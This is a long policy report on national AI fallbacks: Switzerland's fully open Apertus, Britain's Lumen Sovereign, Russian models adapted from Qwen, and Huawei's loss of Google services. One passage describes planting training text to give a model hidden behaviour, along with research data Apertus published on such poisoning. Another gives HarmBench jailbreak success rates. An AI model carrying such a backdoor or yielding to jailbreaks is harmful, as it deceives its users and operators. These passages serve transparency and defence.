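Much of the team's work was finding out why the machine kept slowing down or crashing. A fault in Nvidia's driver made performance unpredictable, a bug in Linux crashed whole nodes, and the file storage was too slow. After fixing these problems, the team estimated that it could repeat the training in about 90 days on 4,096 accelerators. Few people outside large companies have this experience, which can't be gained by downloading a finished model.

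The team used foreign models in the later stage that turned Apertus into a chatbot. A scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 rated Apertus's answers to ordinary questions. For controversial subjects, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven principles that draw on constitutional values such as neutrality and federalism. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B then rated possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones.

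The team used Qwen, a Chinese model, to judge how well Apertus kept to Swiss values, so Apertus is less purely Swiss than "from scratch" suggests. This doesn't expose Switzerland to a withdrawal, because the team can store Qwen's weights.

### What a fully open model adds

A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The Apertus team published the training code, the tests, a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and the scripts that assemble the data. Mozilla's survey of open releases showed that this is rare.

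Publishing the training data makes Apertus easier to trust. An attacker can give a model hidden behaviour by planting text in its training data, and anyone who suspects this can search the Apertus data for such text. The team also added artificial text for research on this kind of poisoning, and published that too. Nobody can read all 15 trillion tokens, so a search finds only what somebody thinks to look for, but Kimi K3's users can't search its training data at all.

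Another country could also use the code and checkpoints to repeat the training, or to resume it partway through with different text. Few will repeat all of it, because of the cost. Resuming is cheaper, but many projects need only the final weights. AI Singapore could have made its Apertus version of SEA-LION from those alone.

The legal benefit is more immediate for a ministry. The team used only openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It also applied the opt-outs in place as of January 2025 to pages collected in earlier years, and it filtered out personal information.

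It also used a method called Goldfish to stop the model from repeating its training text word for word. Training normally corrects the model's prediction of every token. Goldfish skips the correction for a small share of tokens, and skips the same ones whenever a passage reappears, so the model never learns the complete passage. This worked even for passages repeated 128 times during training. It failed for some classic books because copies on the web differed slightly in spacing. Goldfish therefore skipped different tokens in different copies, and the model could learn the whole text by combining them.

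These precautions reduce the risk of a copyright claim without removing it, since a website that never opted out hasn't given permission either.

### The computing and its cost

Training a model like Apertus takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For the larger model, that gives

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

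The team's more detailed estimate of Apertus's training compute is 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023 (about three times as much), and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025 (about 74 times as much). The estimates for closed models are rough because the companies don't publish the figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, is a closer match to Apertus. It has the same number of parameters and was trained on about as many tokens.

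The Swiss Confederation funded the project, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). The project's cost can be estimated from the main training run, which used about 6 million accelerator-hours, roughly 700 times as many as SEA-LION v4.8 did.

- Renting that much time would cost $18 million at $3 an hour, or $60 million at the deliberately high $10 used for SEA-LION.
- Ninety people working full time for a year at $150,000 each would cost $13.5 million. Many of the contributors were probably part-time, so this is a high guess.

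The total cost is somewhere between $30 million and $75 million. Electricity is a small part of that. The team estimates that the accelerators used 5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $750,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Scores at release

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished Apertus chatbot with other open models. OLMo 2, from an American non-profit institute, is also fully open, while Llama and Qwen are only open-weight. The last row covers tests the team set aside and never used to guide development.

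| Average score | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 57.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| Tests kept aside | 51.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 56.0 |

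Apertus scored below both open-weight models of its own size in all five rows. In three, it even scored below Qwen3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. It did best on cultural knowledge, where it led the fully open models, but on the team's own questions about Switzerland it scored 67 to Llama 3.3's 74. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 63 on those questions, against 61 for Qwen3 8B.

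Before the chatbot training, the larger Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests, 67.5 to 67.3. Much of its later deficit in mathematics and coding probably comes from its lack of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which most of its rivals had. A later version can add this step at far less cost than a new training run. The deficit in factual knowledge, 58.9 to 66.7, may be harder to fix. Leaving out websites and dividing the training among so many languages both lower the score, although the team didn't measure how much of the gap they explain.

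The comparison included no closed models, so it can't show exactly how far Apertus was behind GPT-5, which had come out a month earlier, but the GPQA results give a rough idea. On this set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Apertus got 31% right, and random guessing would get 25%. Llama 3.3, which was nine months old and had never been a frontier model, got about 60%.

### Apertus 1.5 and its users

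The successor, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3. It can process images and audio. Its developers say that it reasons, follows instructions and uses tools better than the first version, but the announcement by ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) gives no test scores to show by how much. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, said it was not an entirely new model. His colleague Imanol Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

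The canton of Ticino uses the first version of Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own systems. Bajour, a Basel news site, runs it locally to prepare news about the city's politics and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. EPFL researchers have used it as one of the bases for a family of medical models.

Ticino's translation service is a small but working local fallback. If every American provider left, the canton's officials could keep translating. Translation is also a task that a weaker model can handle.

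### Britain's Lumen Sovereign

Britain is also backing a national model, but a company is building it. Cosine, a London start-up that makes coding tools, is training Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, the country's largest supercomputer, with support from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others have signed a memorandum to help design the model for banks, defence companies and similar users.

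In *UK Sovereign AI*, the University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, calls the Fable 5 shutdown "the perfect example of the risk" and describes the Cosine model as Britain's answer. But Cosine announced the coalition on 8 June, four days before the American order, so the project was not a reaction to the shutdown.

Cosine's technical description in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) suggests that the company won't build the model from scratch, although The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reported that it would. The description says Cosine will "upcycle" a proven design to a larger size and apply continual pre-training, the method AI Singapore uses on foreign base models. The budget is 500,000 hours on the same type of accelerator as in Alps, a twelfth of the hours Apertus took, which would be very little for a frontier model trained from scratch. The description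 doesn't name the starting model, but Cosine's earlier Lumen Outpost was a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, according to its model card, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026).

Lumen Sovereign could still serve as a fallback if it is built on a foreign base model, since customers will be able to run it on machines with no outside connection. But Britain would then need a new foreign base model for each big improvement, as Singapore does.

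Cosine has not yet released Lumen Sovereign. The company was aiming for late 2026, but its website, *Sovereign AI you control*, now lists versions with 1 trillion and 200 billion parameters as available from the first quarter of 2027.

### Is a weaker home-made model worth paying for?

The main argument for Apertus is that the strongest open models are Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". A country that can train its own model doesn't need Beijing or Washington to keep allowing models to be published. It also has people who understand how training goes wrong and can help test and adapt foreign models.

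Jonathan Richard Schwarz, head of AI research at Thomson Reuters, argues against training from scratch in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. He says that doing so with a billion dollars "might just produce something that is competitive". His company improves existing open models instead, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the Apertus scores support it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* similarly argues that Britain should set up a national open-source AI laboratory rather than copy the big companies.

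The critics are right about the first months after a withdrawal. Switzerland certainly has Apertus and could easily run it. At 16 bits, the larger version needs 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H200s with memory left to serve users. But any government that had downloaded Llama 3.3 could run that model just as easily and would get better answers. Apertus also isn't especially efficient for its quality. It uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, about two-thirds as many as the much stronger Kimi K3 uses.

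Trust is a better reason to choose Apertus, because its training data is public. A ministry would still have to add its own filters. In HarmBench tests, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 32% of the time against Apertus, 39% against Llama 3.3 and 11% against Qwen2.5 72B. The team chose not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks because anyone with the weights could, in its view, undo the training.

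Switzerland's investment lets it train newer models, which it couldn't do just by downloading one. During the main Apertus run, each accelerator averaged about 312 trillion operations a second. If all 10,752 accelerators in Alps worked at that rate, they could match the computation used to train GPT-4 in about ten weeks and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. Alps has other users, and its chips are American, but the chips already in Lugano would keep working through an export ban, so Switzerland could keep producing new models for years without anyone's permission.

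Apertus would still fall further behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If Switzerland kept its budget level for three years, the ratio of the leaders' spending to its own would grow by a factor of 8 to 43. Better methods would still improve each new Apertus, but a stored copy of K3 might well remain the stronger model for most of that time. The sensible arrangement for Switzerland is to keep both K3, or a similar model, for harder work and the Apertus team, which could maintain that model and train a replacement if no more foreign weights arrive.

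## Russia since 2022: sanctions, departing vendors and Chinese weights

Russia has already lost access to many foreign providers, a loss that Singapore and Switzerland are still only preparing for. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western companies stopped selling it software, cloud services and chips, but anyone in Russia could still download open weights. How the withdrawal worked matters for planning a fallback, regardless of whether the sanctions were right.

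### What stopped working, and when

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States announced export controls on chips and other technology the same day. On 2 March, Oracle suspended its operations in Russia, and SAP, the German business software company, said it would stop new sales there. Microsoft made the same announcement as SAP on 4 March. Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new Russian customers on 8 March, and Nvidia stopped selling in Russia that month.

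Most of these decisions affected new purchases. A company that already had Windows or SAP's accounting software on its own machines could keep using it, but vendor support ended and updates became harder to get. By June 2022, Russian users could no longer download Windows installation files from Microsoft's website. Subscriptions became a problem later, when they came up for renewal.

Many existing cloud customers kept their services for about two years. In December 2023 the European Union banned supplying Russian companies with business-management and design software, and in March 2024 Microsoft began cutting Russian companies off from its cloud products. An American ban on cloud services and technical support for the same kinds of software took effect that September. Russian companies had much more warning than Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, but those that relied most on cloud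 services still had the most to replace.

Moscow had wanted some of this separation. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes a 2015 law that set up a register of Russian software. Government bodies generally could not buy a foreign product if the register had a suitable Russian one. Atlantic Council's *Russia’s Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024) calls isolation "both a reality and a desired goal for Moscow" and lists sanctions, departing companies and the emigration of skilled workers among the causes.

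Russia never had official access to the leading AI services. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there when it released the service nine months after the invasion, and Anthropic and Google did not offer Claude and Gemini there either. The block that OpenAI announced in June 2024 only closed workarounds. Russia is therefore good evidence of what a country can build on open weights without access to the best closed models, but weaker evidence about switching to open weights in an emergency.

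### Russian models that started as Qwen

Russia had capable AI developers before the war, including the search company Yandex and Sber, the country's largest bank. Several of their competitors, and Yandex itself, now build on Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Developer | Starting weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | Qwen2.5-32B | Yandex's statement |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | Yandex's statement |
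| T-Pro 1.0 | T-Bank | Qwen2.5 | Developer's model card |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | Developer's paper |
| Cotype | MTS, a telecoms company | Qwen2.5-32B | Tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| GigaChat | Sber | None | Sber's own account |

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* carries both Yandex's explanation and the results of the newspaper's tests. Yandex said that starting Alice from Qwen's weights cut the training time by "an order of magnitude" compared with starting from random numbers. Not everything at Yandex comes from Qwen, since the company trained the small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch.

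Russian law has adjusted to developers' reliance on foreign components. An early draft of the country's AI bill would have required favoured models to be built only by Russian citizens and only with Russian data. *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the oil company Rosneft, the online retailer Wildberries and others objected, warning that the rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% because all Russian systems use foreign components and open datasets.

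The government then created two categories of model. The developer of a "sovereign" model must carry out every stage of the work itself and be able to repeat it. A "national" model may contain foreign components, including open-licence ones, so it can be a Chinese model that a Russian developer has trained further. Antipov's sources expected Sber's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. The law, which Interfax (2026) reported in July, kept both categories.

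### What the extra training achieved

T-Bank's technology arm, T-Tech, gives the fullest account of such an adaptation in *T-pro 2.0* (2025). T-Tech started with the tokenizer, which AI Singapore had left unchanged in its Nemotron version of SEA-LION. It replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in Qwen's vocabulary with pieces of Cyrillic words. Across eight languages written in Cyrillic, the average word now takes 2.71 tokens instead of 3.63, or 25% fewer.

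The team then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, about half of them in Russian. A larger Qwen model rewrote all the answers. For later stages, Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight model, produced sample answers, and a scoring model built from Qwen picked the best.

T-Tech also added speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it normally takes to produce one. This made T-Pro about 1.85 times as fast. Together with the shorter tokenization, it could let a country that can't buy more chips produce roughly 2.5 times as much Russian text per second on each chip it has (1.85 ÷ 0.75), though the gain shrinks when a server is busy.

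T-Tech compared T-Pro with its base model and with its Russian rivals:

| Test (out of 100) | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | GigaChat 2 Max | YandexGPT 5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability in Russian (MERA) | 66.0 | 58.2 | 67.0 | – |
| Knowledge (ruMMLU-Pro) | 69.7 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 60.4 |
| Answers to hard requests (Arena Hard Ru) | 91.1 | 84.0 | 61.4 | 19.1 |
| School olympiad mathematics (T-Math) | 54.1 | 52.9 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
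| Science questions (ruGPQA) | 59.1 | 60.6 | 47.5 | 35.4 |

The adaptation improved T-Pro's conversation and general Russian but did almost nothing for its reasoning, which came with the downloaded Qwen weights. Across the paper's eight reasoning tests, T-Pro averages 66.2 and the unmodified Qwen 66.0.

The other two Russian models, GigaChat 2 Max and YandexGPT 5 Pro, may have scored low partly because they are not reasoning models, unlike T-Pro and Qwen3. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model either, scored only 10.6 on T-Math. A DeepSeek model judged the conversation tests, and it may favour a model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers.

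YandexGPT 5 Pro may not have improved on its base in every respect. According to LLM Reference, it did better than Qwen2.5-32B in 64% of comparisons. But T-Tech's model card for the earlier *T-pro-it-1.0* gives the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B a score of 63.7 on ruMMLU-Pro, above the 60.4 that Yandex's model got in the later paper. T-Tech competes with Yandex and may have changed the test in between, so these scores are only a hint that users preferred its answers without the model having more knowledge.

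### GigaChat, the home-trained exception

Sber says in *GigaChat Family* (2025) and elsewhere that it trained GigaChat from scratch for Russian. In January 2025, The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that GigaChat MAX was based on DeepSeek's code, and Sber's developers have acknowledged that DeepSeek V3 inspired their work. Neither point means that GigaChat contains DeepSeek's weights, because a team can copy DeepSeek's published designs and still do all the training itself. As with Apertus, the training is what matters for a fallback.

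Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that the first open GigaChat models scored significantly below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and thought the closed versions' scores looked implausibly high. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competing AI developer, but the published scores supported his criticism of the open models.

GigaChat has improved a good deal since then. Sber's July 2026 model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a model that uses 28 billion of its 432 billion parameters for each token. It averages 60.1 over fifteen tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model about seven months older. GigaChat leads by 67.3 to 61.7 on MERA but trails by 13.5 to 29.2 on command-line tasks. These are Sber's own measurements. Sber also published training checkpoints, so outsiders can look for signs of borrowed weights.

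Sber makes fairly modest claims when it sells abroad. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya of Reuters that a sovereign model for a developing country would at first be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", but that it would fit the buyer's values.

### Chips from before the war

Russia makes no advanced chips. Its supercomputers still run on Nvidia chips from before the invasion, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. That is bad for an ambitious AI industry, but it also shows that accelerators can stay useful for almost five years after their manufacturer leaves.

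For a while, traders replaced some of the lost supply through parallel imports, goods brought in through other countries without the manufacturer's consent, but this route is now closing. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the firm Kodik showing that the number of AI servers arriving this way fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. The Wall Street Journal had already reported an 84% fall in AI-chip imports in 2024, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The Journal's figure misses some shipments through third countries, so it is not directly comparable with Kodik's.

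Small chips seem to reach Russia more easily than servers do. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Western components still play a decisive role in Russian drones and that China supplies less than 9% of the parts that enable their AI.

China has not filled the gap in servers either. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went there in May 2026 to ask for its most advanced chips, and a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. In October a government working group proposed letting critical infrastructure and state systems use foreign graphics chips, because there are no Russian ones, as CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) reports.

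Russian companies could also rent machines abroad. President Putin recently signed a decree that lets them use foreign data centres with the security services' permission. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate because Yandex already operates there and Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips. However, Freedom Holding's owner cut business ties with Russia, and neither Yandex nor Sber has said that it will move anything. Washington could also put pressure on Kazakhstan over the use of these machines by threatening to stop chip sales there.

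The decree followed Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian data centres. The sites hit in October held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. A country at risk of war should keep copies of its model weights in several places, which costs very little.

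### Why the shortage hurts training most

Yandex trained an early model for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100s, according to immers.cloud, a company that rents out accelerators. If each chip managed 125 trillion operations a second, 40% of its rated speed, the cluster would perform 10<sup>17</sup>. The six-operations rule used for Apertus then gives the time for two different jobs:

- T-Pro's 40 billion tokens: 6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about 21 hours.
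- Apertus from scratch: 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 780 days.

The first figure excludes later tuning and generating the training text, but the difference is too large for this to matter much. A company with a few hundred old chips can adapt somebody else's model in days, while training a mid-sized one from scratch would take years on the same chips.

Inference also needs little hardware. Customers of MTS's cloud used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, eleven times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). (The separate figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi add up to slightly more.) Spread over about 120 working days, that is 3.3 billion tokens a day, close to the 3.5 billion used by the 50,000 officials in the Kimi K3 example, who needed 72 accelerators at the busiest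 time.

If MTS counts input as well as output, as cloud companies usually do, a hundred or so modern accelerators could have processed all the tokens. Even if every token was output, a few hundred would have been enough. Russia's chips are older and slower, but most of the tokens went through Qwen models, which are much smaller than K3. After a few more years of elevenfold growth, though, demand would exceed what any stock of pre-war chips could handle.

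T-Tech's public demonstration of T-Pro serves about 20 people at once on a single Nvidia H100. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia before it began shipping the H100, so T-Tech must have obtained the chip through an intermediary or rented it abroad. Running a freely downloadable model may therefore still depend on grey-market hardware.

### What open weights replaced

On Yandex's platform for business customers, the company's own models accounted for 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, Qwen for 21.2% and DeepSeek for 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Some of Yandex's own models were developed from Qwen, so dependence on foreign weights is greater than the Qwen and DeepSeek shares alone.

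Another 7.5% came from GPT-OSS, which OpenAI published for download. Yandex also lists Google's Gemma among the models it offers. OpenAI and Google don't provide their chatbots in Russia, but Yandex can sell the use of these models because it can run the downloaded files itself.

Russian companies also didn't need an agreement with Beijing to use open weights. T-Bank only had to download Qwen, whereas Gref had to negotiate for chips and apparently did not get a deal. In early 2025 The Moscow Times judged Chinese laboratories to be largely uninterested in the Russian market, but this did not affect Russians who used their models.

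Russian companies also use intermediaries to reach foreign AI services that they cannot download. They spend 100–150 million a month, presumably in roubles, on this unofficial access, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026). That is only $1.2–1.8 million, but the market barely existed at the end of 2025. Chinese open-weight models are legal and easy to pay for in Russia, so these customers presumably want something better. They could lose access whenever the provider notices the resale.

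Open-weight models did not help companies replace SAP or Oracle. Companies had to rely on old installed copies or Russian products, and the 2015 register had given Russian suppliers a head start. Foreign open-source software also helped. UNITED24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values* reports that an officially registered AI assistant for Russian officials runs on Ollama and ChromaDB, two free American programs. The outlet is Ukrainian and has a motive to embarrass Moscow.

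### Russia against the five conditions

Russia meets the condition of possession easily. Its companies hold Chinese and American weights as well as their own.

Russia has enough computing capacity for today's business use and for fine-tuning, but not to compete at the frontier. Holding K3's 1.56 terabytes would take at least twenty older accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, which means three servers of eight, and Moonshot's 4-bit format may run badly on chips that old. Russia can find three servers, but it would struggle to find the hundreds it would need to offer K3 to everyone, or to replace them as they fail.

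The models are adequate for writing, summarising and answering questions in Russian. Qwen handled Russian reasonably well even before T-Bank modified it, scoring 58.2 on MERA against GPT-4o's 64.2. The market for unofficial access suggests that the models are not good enough for everything.

The government has dealt with only part of the problem of trust. To count as sovereign or national, a model must process requests and store data in Russia, and comply with Russian laws and "spiritual and moral values". These rules control where data is kept and what the model tells people, but complying with them would not reveal hidden behaviour in weights from Alibaba. Many Russian companies also use Alibaba's Qwen models that have neither status.

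Yandex and T-Bank have so far been able to update their Chinese base models, and both moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 when Alibaba published it. If Beijing stopped such releases, both would have to keep adapting old base models, while Sber could go on training new versions of GigaChat. But Sber relies on ageing machines for that training, so over several years the chip shortage would make it harder for Sber to update its models too.

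### How much a small state could copy

Adapting a model is the easiest part of Russia's approach to copy. Thirty-two accelerators running at the average speed of those that trained Apertus could do T-Pro's main training in about nine days. As in Singapore, the machines would cost much less than the staff.

A small state would struggle to keep enough specialists. Yandex and Sber had trained large models before foreign suppliers cut them off, and they kept enough engineers to continue even though many left. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad. Yandex's founder set up one of them, Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands and sells AI computing power to Microsoft. A country that starts with thirty specialists and loses half of them might be unable to keep even a downloaded model running safely.

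Chips may be less of a problem for a small state than for Russia, because a small state needs so few. The K3 installation for 50,000 officials takes eighteen servers, including duplicates. The tens of servers that still reached Russia in 2026 would be enough for a small government, though they are almost nothing for Russia's AI industry. But a small government would be unwise to rely on smugglers and a six-month wait when it can buy the servers legally before a crisis.

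## Huawei after losing Google's Android services

Russia lost software, cloud services and chips over the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much damage each loss did. By contrast, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, lost its American suppliers in stages. In May 2019 a US order cut it off from Google's apps, but it could still use Android's open-source code, and it kept its supply of advanced chips for another sixteen months.

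### What Huawei kept and what it lost

On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence for everything under American export rules and set a "presumption of denial" for applications. It cited an indictment accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the company on ten of twelve counts, including sanctions violations, according to Sumahon's *ファーウェイに有罪評決* (2026), a Japanese report citing Reuters.

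Google publishes the core of Android as the Android Open Source Project (AOSP). This code starts the phone, draws the screen and runs apps. Any manufacturer can download and change it. Published source code generally falls outside American export rules, so the order didn't stop Huawei from using it. As AnandTech's *Huawei CEO Richard Yu Q&A* explains, Huawei could build phones on AOSP without dealing with Google.

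Google Mobile Services is proprietary, and manufacturers have to license it. It includes the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, along with programming interfaces that other companies' apps rely on. When Huawei lost access, some of those apps broke too. A taxi app, for example, may use Google's interfaces to draw the map and to alert the passenger when the car arrives. On a phone without them, the app may install but show an empty map.

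The order spared people who already owned a Huawei phone. In a February 2020 statement, printed in full in CnTechPost's *Google warns users of risks of sideloading its apps on Huawei devices* (2020), Google promised updates for models on sale by 16 May 2019, for "as long as it is permitted". It would not certify newer models, and it blocked its services on them even if the owner installed the apps by hand. The permission for older phones depended on a temporary licence for certain dealings with Huawei, which the US Commerce Department extended in May 2020 only until 13 August, according to JD Supra.

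Huawei launched its first major phones without Google's apps, the Mate 30 series, in Germany on 19 September 2019. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, talked about the phones for 88 minutes and spent two minutes on the missing Google apps and Huawei's replacements.

### Phone sales in China and abroad

| Year | Shipped in China (millions) | Shipped abroad (millions) | Worldwide (millions) |
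|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 105 | 101 | 206 |
| 2019 | 141 | 100 | 241 |
| 2020 | 125 | 64 | 189 |
| 2021 | – | – | under 36 |
| 2024 | 46.5 | 2.4 | 48.9 |
| 2025 | 46.8 | "several million" | – |

The figures for 2018 to 2020 are rounded estimates by the research firm IDC and include Honor, a cheaper brand that Huawei sold in November 2020. The 2021 figure is calculated from the fall of more than 81% reported in PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor. Counterpoint Research's *Huawei says its AI phone has 'emotions' trained by DeepSeek* (2025) gives the 2024 total and the share sold in China. The Chinese figure for 2025 comes from Omdia's *Mainland China’s Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025*. Yu described current yearly sales abroad as "several million".

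### Google's services or the chips?

Huawei designed its own phone chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made the advanced ones. On 15 May 2020, the US Commerce Department began requiring foreign manufacturers to get an American licence before supplying Huawei with certain chips. Orders already in production could still ship until mid-September. In August, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced that the department was closing gaps in the rule and adding another 38 Huawei affiliates to its Entity List. So from May 2019 to September 2020, Huawei had no Google services for its new phones but could still get advanced chips.

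Huawei's sales in China show the effect of the chip cut-off alone, because the company couldn't use Google's apps there anyway, according to Engadget's *Google suspends Huawei's Android support* (2019). Its Chinese sales rose by a third in 2019. Its share of the market then fell from 41% in the third quarter of 2020 to 22% in the fourth, according to Display Daily's *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020*. It shipped 18.8 million phones in that fourth quarter, down from 33.3 million a year earlier, according to Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021). Both shipment figures include Honor, so the sale of the brand doesn't explain the drop.

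Canalys estimated that Huawei's European shipments fell 16% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2019, while its Chinese shipments rose 31%. No Huawei phone had lost Google's apps yet, so shops and customers must have been reacting to the uncertainty. In 2020 Huawei's sales outside China fell 36%. The pandemic explains some of this drop, but Samsung's worldwide sales fell only 14% that year.

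Huawei probably slowed the damage abroad by continuing to sell older designs. The British mobile network Three told customers in *Huawei and Google* that two phones launched since March 2020, the P30 Lite New Edition and the P smart 2020, still had Google's services.

Losing Google reduced Huawei's foreign sales by perhaps a third in the first full year, and losing the chips nearly halved its Chinese sales in one quarter. The two effects on foreign sales are hard to separate after 2020. Honor regained access to Google and to foreign chips once it was independent. It shipped more than 71 million phones in 2025, and foreign markets made up over half of its sales, according to Jiemian's *Honor overseas sales exceed 50% for first time*. Huawei has had phone chips again since 2023, now made in China, and has recovered at home but hardly at all abroad. The obvious reason is the lack of Google's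 apps, but according to CNBC's *Huawei doubles down on smartphones as EV sales slow* (2026), Yu also blames a shortage of chips and hopes that Chinese factories will one day make enough for foreign sales.

### Building a replacement

Huawei already had an app store, AppGallery, which it had opened in China in 2011 and in other countries in 2018. It replaced the rest of Google's software in stages:

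- August 2019: HarmonyOS, Huawei's own operating system, first appeared on televisions.
- September 2019: the Mate 30 came with Huawei Mobile Services in place of Google's apps and interfaces.
- June 2021: HarmonyOS reached phones. It still used AOSP code and ran Android apps.
- October 2024: Huawei released HarmonyOS NEXT, which has no Android code and doesn't run ordinary Android apps.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had hoped to avoid much of this work. He said in Huawei's *Sky News Interview mit Ren Zhengfei* that adapting HarmonyOS to phones would take time, and that the company was waiting to see whether the US government would let Google work with it again.

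Yu says writing an operating system is easier than getting other companies to write apps for it. He pointed out that Microsoft's Windows Phone, Samsung's bada and Nokia's Symbian all failed to build a lasting base of apps (ifeng, *余承东谈华为未来十年*, 2026). Those companies had plenty of money and engineers, but developers don't want to write for a phone few people own, and people don't want a phone without their bank's app.

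HarmonyOS NEXT launched with about 15,000 apps and services, according to Yu in a report on LINE Today. A year later, Counterpoint Research still listed limited app compatibility as a problem for Huawei, even in China. By October 2026 Huawei counted more than 450,000 apps and services and over 90 million devices on the two latest versions, according to its release *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026), published on LiveNews.co.nz. The number of full apps is probably much smaller, since Shenzhen Government Online reported that about 23,000 of some 400,000 had completed "native HarmonyOS adaptation".

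Phones that Huawei sells abroad still run software based on Android's open code, seven years after the order. Yu plans to take HarmonyOS to foreign markets in the next one to three years.

### What carries over to AI

Open-weight models are like AOSP, the open-source version of Android, in that the original developer can't recall what it has released. Huawei could bring out a new phone four months after the order because it already had the code. It could also get newer versions because Google kept publishing them for everyone. The mobile operator Three listed Huawei's P40 Pro, from 2020, as running Android 10, which Google had released after the order. A country that relies on Kimi K3 likewise needs Moonshot or someone else to keep publishing newer models.

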